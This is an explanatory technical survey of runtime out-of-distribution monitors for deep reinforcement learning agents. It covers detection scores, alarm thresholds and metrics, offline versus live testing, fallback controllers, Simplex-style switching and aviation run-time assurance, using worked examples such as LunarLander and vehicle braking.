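# Runtime monitors for out-of-distribution detection in deep reinforcement learning, and how they differ from offline testing

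## What a runtime monitor does and how a recorded-data test differs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A transition is one move from a state through an action to the next state. An episode is a run of transitions from a starting state to an end point or a time limit, and a trajectory is the stored record of a run. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the sum of future rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network supplies the policy.

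LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, recurs throughout this literature. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, used a version whose state is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of turning, and one for each leg to show whether it is touching the ground. The policy can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. After training, the researchers froze the policy so that later experience could not change it. Engineers who deploy a frozen policy rely on conditions staying close to those in training.

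A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the conditions the agent was trained in. The difference can be in the observations, the effects of actions or the dynamics, meaning how the world moves from one state to the next. When an agent trained by day operates at night, the change is sensory, because the agent observes something different but the world works as before. When tyres lose their grip, the dynamics change, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call a semantic shift.

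### Why the policy gives no warning

A trained network with fixed weights returns an action for any input of the right size, and it has no output that means "unfamiliar". For example, if it estimates a value for each of four engine commands, one command will get the highest value whether the input describes an ordinary descent or noise from a broken sensor. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that learned policies far from their training conditions tend to produce unpredictable outputs without signalling any uncertainty.

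The margin between the top output and the next is a poor guide too. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that classifiers built with ReLUs, very common units that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their data. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and behaves in each as an affine function, a linear map plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, the network eventually becomes a single affine function $Vtx + a$, a lemma that *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) also uses. The gap between two class scores then usually grows in proportion to $t$. With two classes, softmax, which turns scores into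 probabilities, gives the leading class a probability of 0.88 when the gap is 2 and 0.99995 when it is 10.

These results concern classifiers and very distant inputs, so they do not prove that a policy will be overconfident in light fog. But a policy network with the same units has the same geometry, so a wide margin for its highest-scoring action is not evidence that training included similar inputs.

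Agents also differ from classifiers in that their actions help determine their later inputs, whereas an image classifier's label doesn't affect the next picture. If the lander's engine control sticks and repeats an old command, the craft can drift into tilts and speeds that training barely covered, even though every sensor reading is correct.

### One step of a monitored agent

A runtime monitor runs beside the frozen policy. At each step, its detector computes a score that is higher when the situation looks less like training. An alarm rule turns scores into alarms, and further logic hands control to a fallback, such as stopping, a simpler controller or a human. Haider and colleagues give an algorithm for the scoring part. With a hand-over added, one control step runs as follows.

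1. The agent reads the state $s_t$.
2. The policy returns an action $a_t$, and the detector predicts the state that should follow.
3. The agent carries out $a_t$, and the sensors deliver the actual next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. The detector compares prediction with outcome and turns the difference into a score.
5. The alarm rule compares the score with a threshold, which the engineers fixed beforehand on clean data: trajectories collected under training conditions with no fault.
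6. If the score is below the threshold, the policy acts again from $s_{t+1}$. Otherwise the fallback chooses the next action.

Like any score that depends on the outcome of an action, prediction error can be computed only after $a_t$ has taken effect, so the earliest action an alarm can prevent is $a_{t+1}$. A detector that uses only the incoming state could block $a_t$ itself, but it would miss a fault that appears only in how the environment responds.

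*Progress Probes P^2* (2026), on monitoring robot policies, has a compact definition of the moment of alarm. Write $\tau_t$ for the trajectory up to step $t$, $s(\tau_t)$ for its score and $\delta$ for the threshold. The detection time is

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\},$$

the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. The event to catch in that paper is failure at the task, which can happen in perfectly familiar conditions. The definition carries over to OOD monitors unchanged.

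Runtime verification is a related practice in software engineering, in which a monitor checks a running program against a written specification. The specification might require a program to confirm that a list has another item before requesting one. Breaking that rule is an error by definition. An OOD monitor usually has no such rule. It compares the current step with clean data, so an alarm means that the step is unusual, but not necessarily dangerous, and the absence of an alarm does not show that the step is safe. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that alarms cannot guarantee safety, since a missed fault lets a hazardous operation continue and repeated false alarms lead operators to ignore later ones.

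### Four measures on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives five clean steps the scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. A fault begins, and its first five steps score 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, in that order.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD step scores higher than a random clean step, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The ten scores form 25 pairs of one OOD and one clean step, and the OOD step scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

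FPR at 95% TPR (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate) is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD steps. With only five OOD steps, all of them must be caught, so the threshold has to drop to 3. This also flags the clean scores 4, 5 and 8, giving a result of 0.60. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because developers can measure it. However, measuring it requires labelled OOD steps, and none are available in service for a fault that has not yet occurred.

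The other two measures describe a detector whose threshold is already fixed. The clean alarm rate is the share of clean time steps on which the detector raises an alarm. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the change and the first alarm.

| Alarm at a score of | Clean alarm rate | OOD steps caught | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 0 | 2 of 5 | 3 steps |
| 6 or more | 0.20 | 4 of 5 | 1 step |
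| 3 or more | 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 0 steps |

The AUROC is 0.80 in every row, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the scores arrive. If the fault's scores arrived as 10, 9, 7, 6, 3, the AUROC would stay the same, but the strictest threshold would raise an alarm immediately instead of three steps late. Of the eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, the one with the best average AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out clean data.

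### Recorded data and live operation

In a recorded-data test, also called offline testing, the monitor scores stored trajectories, so its alarms cannot affect what happens in them. Offline testing is unrelated to offline reinforcement learning, which means training a policy from stored data.

| | Recorded-data test | Live operation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps available to the detector | Possibly the whole trajectory | Past steps only |
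| Threshold | None needed for AUROC | Fixed before the run |
| Computing time | As long as the tester likes | Must fit the control cycle |
| Labels | The tester knows when the fault began | None |
| Effect of an alarm | None on the trajectory | The fallback takes over and changes what follows |

A careful tester can close much of this gap. In their study of transition scores, Mittag and colleagues used no information later than $s_{t+1}$ to score step $t$. They set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from 20 separate clean episodes, and clean alarm rates were close to 0.05 for fourteen of the fifteen detectors. They also measured scoring time, the computing time needed to score one step, by running each detector over saved trajectories and dividing the elapsed time by the number of transitions. The resulting average does not show how long the slowest step would delay a controller.

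The effect of an alarm is harder to reproduce with recorded data. At a clean alarm rate of 0.05, a 500-step episode contains about 25 flagged steps on average. The recorded flight continues after each of them, but in live operation the first alarm could take control from a policy that was working correctly. A recorded-data test also counts a fault as caught even when the alarm comes too late for any fallback to prevent the crash.

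Four of the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench act on the simulator while the policy is flying, so the trajectory includes the policy's response to the fault. However, the detectors still score the trajectory afterwards and no fallback ever takes over, so applying the fault live does not by itself make the test equivalent to using a runtime monitor.

Work on self-driving cars shows how much feedback can matter. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined three networks that steer a car from camera images. Offline, they compared each predicted steering angle with the correct one. Online, they let the network drive in a simulator and watched for safety violations. Every large offline error led to a severe violation online, but many online violations occurred without a large offline error, because small errors accumulated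 as the car drove. The team collected results from more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, and found no conditions that predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71%.

The study tested driving networks without a monitor, so it applies to monitors only by analogy. One close similarity is that a stored trajectory leaves out the feedback from the component under test. In the driving study, that feedback produced the failures the offline test missed.

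### From uncertainty scores to the first benchmarks

Early work focused on the score. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) measured the epistemic uncertainty of the value network, which estimates the future reward of each action. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the world. The researchers trained an agent to cross a 12-by-4 grid from left to right, then tested it on a mirrored version of the task in which it started on the right.

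The bootstrap method used networks with ten output heads, each trained on a different random share of the data, and took the spread of their answers as the uncertainty score. Throughout training, this score was higher in the mirrored grid than in the familiar one. Dropout, which repeats the calculation with random units switched off, was less consistent and sometimes gave the familiar grid the higher score. The team suggested that a detector could pass control to a human supervisor, but did not test a threshold or a hand-over.

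A year later, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from the same Munich group, added a threshold derived from the uncertainty values on the training data. Ensembles again worked reliably, and dropout again failed. The methods in both papers needed a value network. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier et al. (2020) proposed a score for agents that learn a policy directly.

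In 2021, researchers were still building their own test environments, which made results hard to compare. Two benchmarks appeared that year. In July, Danesh and Fern (2021) published *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* and released trajectories from seven simulated control tasks, with 10,000 normal runs per task and 1,000 for each of eight kinds of fault. They started each fault at a random moment and measured AUROC, detection delay and false alarm rate. In December, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), who knew of no earlier benchmark, published *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the physics of two balancing tasks, with gravity in one ranging from a tenth to ten times its normal value, and corrupted the images of the video game Pong.

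The two teams chose their test cases in nearly opposite ways. Danesh and Fern left out faults that made the policy fall or crash soon after onset, since such failures are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran the trained policy in each altered environment and selected those where it failed.

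## Deciding what should raise an alarm

The two benchmarks of 2021 chose their test cases differently partly because researchers had no common definition of what a detector should detect. In image classification, a simple definition is available because the data has labels. If a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, a picture of a frog is OOD because neither label fits it. Reinforcement learning data has no such labels. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often use "OOD detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably, and that some of their definitions conflict.

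*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) adds two difficulties. Testers usually have no record of the correct action for each state, so they can't check at each step whether the policy is in a situation it can't handle. A sequence of inputs may also matter as a whole, even when each input is ordinary.

Nasvytis and colleagues classify a disturbance as a sensory change if it enters after the environment has moved to its next state, and as a dynamics change if it enters before the environment computes that state. These definitions don't determine how large a change must be to deserve an alarm.

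### Three causes of unfamiliarity

Haider and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a situation may be unknown to an agent:

- The environment has changed since training, for example because a lander now carries a heavier load.
- The agent explored too little, so parts of an unchanged environment are new to it. Very rare events belong here.
- The agent learned too little from what it did meet, because training was too short, the network was too small or later training overwrote earlier lessons.

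The researchers call poor exploration and insufficient learning known unknowns, because more testing in the training environment could expose them. They call a changed environment an unknown unknown, and their paper focuses on this cause.

An OOD detector can miss failures caused by insufficient learning. If a state is common in the clean data, its OOD score will be low however badly the policy acts there.

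Clean data can also be much narrower than the policy's experience. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues trained the lander's policy for 210,000 steps, but fitted the detectors to only 30 flights by the finished policy (at most 15,000 steps). A competent policy rarely tumbles, so a detector may flag a tumble even though the policy tumbled often early in training.

### Seven kinds of similarity

The strictest definition treats every state, transition or episode that did not occur in training as unknown. Haider and colleagues see its appeal for safety, since engineers already know how the agent behaves in the situations that did occur. But it leaves no room for generalisation, and almost every state is new when sensor readings are real-valued.

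They therefore list seven ways to judge whether a situation is similar to training. The table adds an example of a change that each would miss.

| Basis of comparison | A situation is familiar if | Example of a missed change |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | The current state is close to a training state | Sensor readings arrive several steps late, but each looks normal |
| Trajectories | The distances to a training trajectory, summed over all steps, are small | A robot arm trembles slightly around its usual path |
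| Transition dynamics | A model of the training environment predicts the next state well | A box starts at the edge of the table but moves as usual |
| Context | Chosen physical parameters, such as friction, match training | A camera comes loose, and no chosen parameter describes it |
| Meaning | The scene contains the same kinds of object, whatever the pixel values | A box looks the same but is much heavier |
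| Reward or value | The expected future reward is similar | The agent enters an unexplored route with the same expected reward as a known one |
| Task | The goal is the same | The gripper wears smooth, but the robot must still pick up boxes |

For single states, the measure can be as simple as $-\lVert s-s'\rVert_p$, the negative distance between two lists of readings. For dynamics, it is $-d(f_\theta(s_t,a_t),\,s_{t+1})$, where $f_\theta$ is a model fitted to training data and $d$ measures its prediction error. Some of the other entries are harder to turn into a score. Haider and colleagues know of no universal measure of similarity in meaning, and the reward is usually unavailable after deployment.

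Prediction error can also miss a persistent sensor fault. Suppose a position sensor starts to read 0.1 too high and keeps doing so. The reading jumps once, but afterwards consecutive readings have the same error, so the movement between them looks normal. Nasvytis and colleagues make a similar argument about a smudge on a camera lens, which causes systematic errors instead of new random ones at each step.

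### A definition by transition probability

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) try to cover several causes of OOD with one definition. They distinguish state-based OOD, where the agent reaches a state it rarely met or one with very uncertain outcomes, from environment-based OOD, where the transition probabilities have changed.

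Their starting point is that a transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. They found this too narrow, because a highly random transition would pass as long as it had been equally random in training. Their final condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))}[s]\neq s_2\right)>\delta.$$

Here $\Pi(s_1)$ is the policy's action in state $s_1$, $T_t$ gives the transition probabilities experienced in training, $s_2$ is the observed next state, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. A step is OOD if the outcome is too likely to differ from the average outcome in training.

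The drawback of this change is that the condition now mixes uncertainty with departure from training. If a gust always pushes the lander one metre left or one metre right, with equal probability, the average outcome is no sideways movement, which never happens. Both real outcomes then count as anomalous, even though both are familiar from training. With real-valued states, the next state also almost never matches the average exactly, so a working detector needs some measure of closeness. Prashant and colleagues use the error of neural networks that reconstruct $s_2$ given $s_1$, and add a conformal guarantee that depends on the threshold.

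The definition does not include harm. It also applies to only one transition at a time, so a long series of individually likely steps can pass even if the whole series is strange. And it assumes that each state's reward stays the same. If part of the landing area became forbidden after training, every transition would keep its old probability.

In their study of transition scores, Mittag and colleagues tested whether transition detectors miss reward changes by altering only the rewards. The detectors' scores stayed byte-for-byte identical. A control detector that received the rewards detected the change, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

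### Unfamiliarity or predicted failure

A monitor can aim to raise an alarm on anything unfamiliar, or only when it predicts that the policy will fail.

One reason to raise an alarm when conditions are unfamiliar is that engineers can test a policy only in conditions they have thought of. If a monitor keeps the policy within conditions comparable to training, test evidence from those conditions remains relevant in deployment. Haider and colleagues use this reasoning to include OOD detection in a safety argument. The monitor also needs no examples of failure, which is useful for faults that have never occurred.

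OOD detection raises false alarms on harmless changes. Haider and colleagues call it "overly sensitive but not very specific". In their robot experiment, 88 of 100 episodes with a box near the table's edge passed without a safety-critical event.

The best-known case for predicting failure comes from image classification. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

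$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside this set. The set belongs to one particular model, so a retrained network needs a new assessment even if its training data has not changed.

The team then used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector on 27 datasets with two networks, and counted how many classification errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new classes of object, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share of errors when the OOD images were distorted or deliberately manipulated. Doubling the brightness of one set of images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected all of them would also discard about four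 correct answers for every wrong one.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to landing aircraft by camera, also judges monitors by whether they predict the deployed model's errors. However, the term "out-of-model-scope" already has a second meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on. The representation could contain those features and the output could still be wrong, so anyone who uses the term in a specification should state which meaning they intend.

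### The failure data a predictor needs

Guérin and colleagues could count errors easily because every image had a correct label. In reinforcement learning, the nearest substitute is the outcome of an episode. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trained a monitor on such outcomes. The monitor uses the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each available action.

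1. Divide each Q-value by a fixed width and round up. States with the same rounded values form one abstract state. In a highway-driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136.
2. Record which abstract states the episode has visited so far.
3. Pass that record to a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged, to estimate the probability of a safety violation.
4. Raise an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the estimate reaches 50%.

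The forest learned from episodes labelled safe or unsafe. An episode was unsafe if a cart balancing a pole moved too far from the centre, a car in a valley crossed the left border, or a car on a highway hit another vehicle.

| Task | Training episodes | Unsafe training episodes | Violations predicted in 1,000 new episodes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 2,200 | 215 | 99 of 99 | 11 |
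| Mountain-Car | 2,200 | 279 | 132 of 132 | 2 |
| Highway driving | 4,000 | 222 | 40 of 59 | 46 |

These results show that a monitor can predict failures when it has seen a couple of hundred similar ones. But a policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes would need about two million episodes to produce 200 failures. Engineers could inject faults to cause failures faster, but the data would cover only the faults they chose.

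The new episodes also came from the same environments as the training episodes, so the failures arose from the policy's weaknesses in familiar conditions. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume that the Q-value patterns that precede a violation will recur. When an abstract state was missing from the training data, they considered either stopping the agent or ignoring that state and continuing to predict from the others. They chose to ignore it because such states were few and the predictions remained accurate, but these states might be the ones that matter after the environment changes.

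An unfamiliarity score can miss failures in ordinary conditions, and a failure predictor has little relevant data when the cause of a failure is new. It therefore makes sense to train a failure predictor where there are enough relevant failures and use an unfamiliarity score elsewhere. Even a monitor without a failure predictor needs to be tested on some labelled failures, or its developers can't tell which alarms were useful.

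Guérin and colleagues also found a less demanding way to improve one monitor. They left misclassified training images out of the data used to fit it, which raised the average share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68. The equivalent for an agent would be to remove failed episodes from the clean data, although they did not test this.

### Writing the specification

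Haider and colleagues propose five design steps: define the operating conditions, work out how unknown events could appear, choose a detector, set its threshold and find a fallback. The first two steps produce a written specification, which should also name the harm that each fault could cause.

A specification should define operating conditions as ranges. Prashant and colleagues, for example, trained a lander with a wind power of 0.3 in the simulator's units and tested values from 0 to 40. A specification that permitted only 0.3 would require an alarm at 0.4, even if the policy landed just as well. Engineers can find a better limit by running the frozen policy at increasing wind strengths and recording where its landings become unsafe.

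The next table shows how the fault entries might look for LunarLander. The nine faults and the signals they disturb come from OOD-RL-Bench, and the harms are examples of what an engineer might add.

| Fault and plausible cause | Where it would appear | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings from a poor sensor | Individual readings and their changes over time | Erratic engine use |
| Readings that drop to zero when a data link fails | Unusual combinations of readings | Wrong command near the ground |
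| Scrambled readings from a software error | Relations between readings, and their order in time | Correction in the wrong direction |
| A sudden shift in the level and spread of readings | The range of individual readings | Steering towards the wrong place |
| Readings up to ten steps late | Mismatch between readings and recent actions | Late braking |
| An engine control that repeats an old command | Mismatch between the command and the movement | Spin or hard landing |
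| Larger movements after a change in mass or engine power | The next state, given the action | Overshooting the pad |
| Altered movement only when the policy commands the main engine | The next state, on those steps only | Failure to slow the descent |
| Movement that changes gradually through wear | Small errors that grow over 200 steps | Loss of control late in the flight |

The middle column shows what the monitor must record. A detector that receives only one state at a time cannot detect a mismatch between readings and actions, so it would miss late readings. If no recorded signal would reveal a fault, the team must add a sensor, protect against the fault in another way or accept the risk in writing.

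### Commanded and executed actions

The stuck engine control in OOD-RL-Bench shows why it matters which record of actions a detector uses. After the fault begins, the policy keeps issuing commands, but the simulator sometimes carries out an old one instead, and at full severity it does so until the episode ends. The trajectory's action column contains only the commands. The benchmark stores the executed actions separately, and the detectors do not use them. Mittag and colleagues compare this to a real fault that is invisible in standard logs.

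Suppose the control sticks while the main engine is firing. The policy then commands the left engine, but the main engine fires again. The log contains the old state, the command "left" and a new state in which the craft has been pushed upwards. Each entry is plausible by itself. A detector can catch the fault only by comparing the movement with the one "left" should have produced, or later, when the craft has drifted into unusual states.

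If the policy commands the main engine, the executed action matches the command and there is nothing to detect. A control stuck on "do nothing" could go undetected through a long stretch of coasting, until the policy tries to brake. Even with a perfect detector, any response would then have to happen within the remaining height.

Recording the executed action removes much of this difficulty. A valve-position or thrust sensor would let the monitor compare the commanded action with the executed one directly. It could then use a fixed rule that needs no model of normal flight, such as "raise an alarm if they disagree for three steps in a row". The sensor can also fail, so the specification needs an entry for that fault.

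Direct measurement also helps to identify the cause. A stuck control can look like a weak engine or a sudden gust from the movement alone. The cause matters when control passes to the fallback, because a simpler controller that sends its commands through the same stuck engine control will be no safer than the policy it replaces.

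## Choosing the fallback and finding how early it must take over

How late an alarm may come depends on what takes over afterwards, so engineers cannot work it out from a list of faults and harms alone. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, developed a rule for deciding when "a trusted controller (human or otherwise)" should replace a policy that plays the arcade game Breakout. In one game with a slightly lighter background than in training, the switch was due at about step 50. The researchers had not chosen a controller to switch to, so it is impossible to tell whether step 50 was early enough.

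Engineers should choose the fallback before the detector, because the fallback determines the last safe switching time, which is the latest step at which handing over still prevents the harm. A detector is useful only if it can raise an alarm before then.

### Twenty steps to an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ is

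$$d_{\text{br}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{10^2}{2\times 5}=10\text{ m}.$$

The vehicle can therefore travel another 10 m before it has to brake, which takes 1 second. At 20 control steps a second, this is 20 steps of half a metre each. For an obstacle at distance $d$ and a controller that runs $f$ steps a second, the number of steps available is

$$N=\frac{f}{v}\left(d-\frac{v^2}{2a}\right).$$

If braking starts after exactly 20 steps, the vehicle stops just as it reaches the obstacle, so any safety margin reduces the limit. The table shows how the limit changes under other assumptions.

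| Change to the example | Braking distance | Whole steps available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 20 |
| The vehicle must stop 1 m short | 10 m | 18 |
| The brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 15 |
| The vehicle travels at 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 9 |
| A wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 0 |

The wet road is the hardest case because the change the monitor should detect also leaves no time to detect it. No detector can solve this, so the engineers would have to calculate the limit using the weakest braking they expect and make the policy drive more slowly. Keeping 20 steps available on the wet road would limit the vehicle to about 7.8 m/s.

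The 20 steps also start when the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle, whether or not a fault has begun. If a sensor fails when the vehicle is 15 m away, only 10 steps remain.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | When it works | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The system stays safe without control | None |
| Stopping | There is room to stop, and the stopping place is safe | Often only the speed |
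| A simpler verified controller | The current state is within the range that engineers verified | Usually position, speed and other readings |
| A learned recovery policy | Its training covered similar states and faults | Usually the same readings as the main policy |
| A human | The person has time to understand the situation and has working controls | A view that doesn't depend on the failed sensor |

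Taking no action is a safe fallback for some systems but disastrous for others. The lander in LunarLander, for example, falls when its engines are off. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and used switching off the pump as the fallback. This needs no sensor, but it can't remove insulin already delivered. The switch must therefore happen early enough that this insulin won't lower the patient's blood glucose too far, which may be well before a reading looks dangerous.

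Stopping usually needs less information than continuing. An aircraft on a runway can still brake if its camera fails, because braking doesn't require knowing its distance from the centre line. A drone is harder to stop safely because landing immediately could put it on a busy road.

A simpler controller is easier to verify than a neural network, but this does not protect it from bad readings. If it shares a position sensor with the policy and that sensor is off by several metres, both may steer towards the obstacle. A learned recovery policy may have the same problem, and because it is also a neural network, it could be outside its own training conditions. A recovery policy helps most when the designers trained it on the expected faults and gave it different sensors from the main policy.

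A human can handle situations that no designer foresaw. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, however, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticise earlier work for assuming that handing over to a human is always safe. In the vehicle example, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and brake would be half a second too late even if the alarm came immediately. A human fallback therefore often needs an automatic one to keep the system safe until the person is ready.

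### Simplex and the recoverable set

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one is older than deep reinforcement learning. Lui Sha set it out in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design, known as the Simplex architecture, as a switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one.

Sha later explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

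Control is harder than sorting, because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Simplex instead rejects any command that might take the system beyond the range in which the simple controller can keep it stable, and allows all others. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight-control software has a simpler backup derived from the control laws of the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range the backup can handle.

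Phan and colleagues define this range precisely. Let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's action in state $s$, let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set for which

$$s\in\mathcal{R}\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal{R},\qquad \mathcal{R}\cap\mathcal{U}=\varnothing.$$

Once the fallback takes over inside this set, the system stays inside, and the set contains no unsafe state. For the braking vehicle, the set consists of all combinations of speed and distance to the obstacle in which the vehicle's braking distance is less than its distance to the obstacle. The last safe switching time is the last step before the vehicle leaves the set.

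The switch to the fallback must happen whenever the policy's proposed action would lead outside $\mathcal{R}$. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to check this:

- Shrink the set by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.
- Simulate the proposed action for one step and see whether the result is still inside.
- Calculate every state that the system could reach in one step and switch if any of them is outside.

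If the model, the sensors and the fallback all work as expected, this check keeps the system safe however strangely the policy behaves. One objection to OOD monitors is therefore that there is no need to score unfamiliarity when a fixed boundary gives a guarantee.

A fault can change the conditions that the switching boundary depends on. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can alter a system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. On the wet road, for example, a switch set for dry braking would hand over 10 m from the obstacle when the vehicle needs 20 m to stop. A sensor fault can cause a similar error. If distance readings arrive ten steps late, the vehicle is 5 m closer to the obstacle than the latest reading indicates, and the switch happens 5 m too late.

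A fixed boundary protects against dangerous actions in conditions that the engineers modelled, while an OOD score can warn that those conditions no longer hold. The OOD alarm must still come while the system is inside the recoverable set, which the fault may have made smaller than the set in the design documents.

### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's standard practice F3269 (ASTM, 2021) describes a safety monitor that disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function. The complex function could be a neural network that engineers cannot certify by the usual methods.

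In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the working group explain the reasoning behind the standard while it was still in draft. They say the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must have the level of assurance that the complex function's job would demand. If a neural network does a safety-critical job, all three must be assured to the safety-critical level. A learned recovery policy would have to reach that level too, which removes much of the appeal of using one.

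The draft also restricts the data that the monitor and the recovery function may use. An extra component checks unassured readings for consistency before they reach either one, so that a fault in the complex function's data does not spread to them.

To decide where the aircraft may operate, designers go through the complex function's intended conditions point by point. At each point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation there. So even a good OOD detector does not justify flying in conditions where no recovery function works.

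The group also says that designers should set the monitor's trigger according to how well the recovery function can return the system to safety. A threshold chosen only to give a convenient number of false alarms would not meet this requirement.

### Keeping a safe fallback available

A monitor can switch to a fallback only if the policy's earlier actions have left one available. Sinha and colleagues therefore restrict the normal controller so that a safe fallback always remains. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state.

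The method is for systems that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. It assumes that a few other measurements, such as speed, stay accurate when the network fails. The designers first choose a recovery set, which is a set of states in which the system can remain safe using only those measurements. A drone that has landed away from a road is in such a set because it no longer needs to see obstacles. The designers also choose how large an error in the network's estimate the normal controller should tolerate.

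At each step, the controller then works as follows.

1. It makes two plans, one for the normal task and one for reaching the recovery set without the camera.
2. It calculates every state that the fallback plan could lead to, allowing for wind and for any tolerated error in the starting estimate.
3. It accepts the pair only if all those states are safe and the fallback plan ends in the recovery set.
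4. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
5. If the monitor raises no alarm at the next step, the controller makes two new plans. If it does, the controller follows the rest of the old fallback plan and then stays in the recovery set.

With $\mathcal{R}_k$ for the states that the fallback could reach after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{X}$ for the safe states and $\mathcal{X}_R$ for the recovery set, the constraints are

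$$\mathcal{R}_k\subseteq\mathcal{X}\;\text{ for }k=0,\dots,T,\qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal{X}_R,\qquad u_t=u^F_t.$$

The last condition makes the normal action $u_t$ equal to the first fallback action $u^F_t$. Without it, the normal action could move the system to a state where the fallback plan no longer works. The system also needs to use the old plan after an alarm, because a new one would start from the estimate that has just become unreliable.

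### What the monitor guarantees

The controller's safety proof assumes that the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the estimation error exceeds the tolerated size. A detector that raises the alarm ten steps later would break the guarantee, unless the designers built that delay into the fallback plan.

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with recorded runs in which they know the true position. From each run with a fault, they take the OOD score at the first excessive error. The threshold is low enough that most of these scores would trigger an alarm. If $n$ runs contained a fault and the designers choose a risk setting $\delta$, then

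$$P(\text{no alarm by the first fault step}\mid\text{a fault occurs})\le\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

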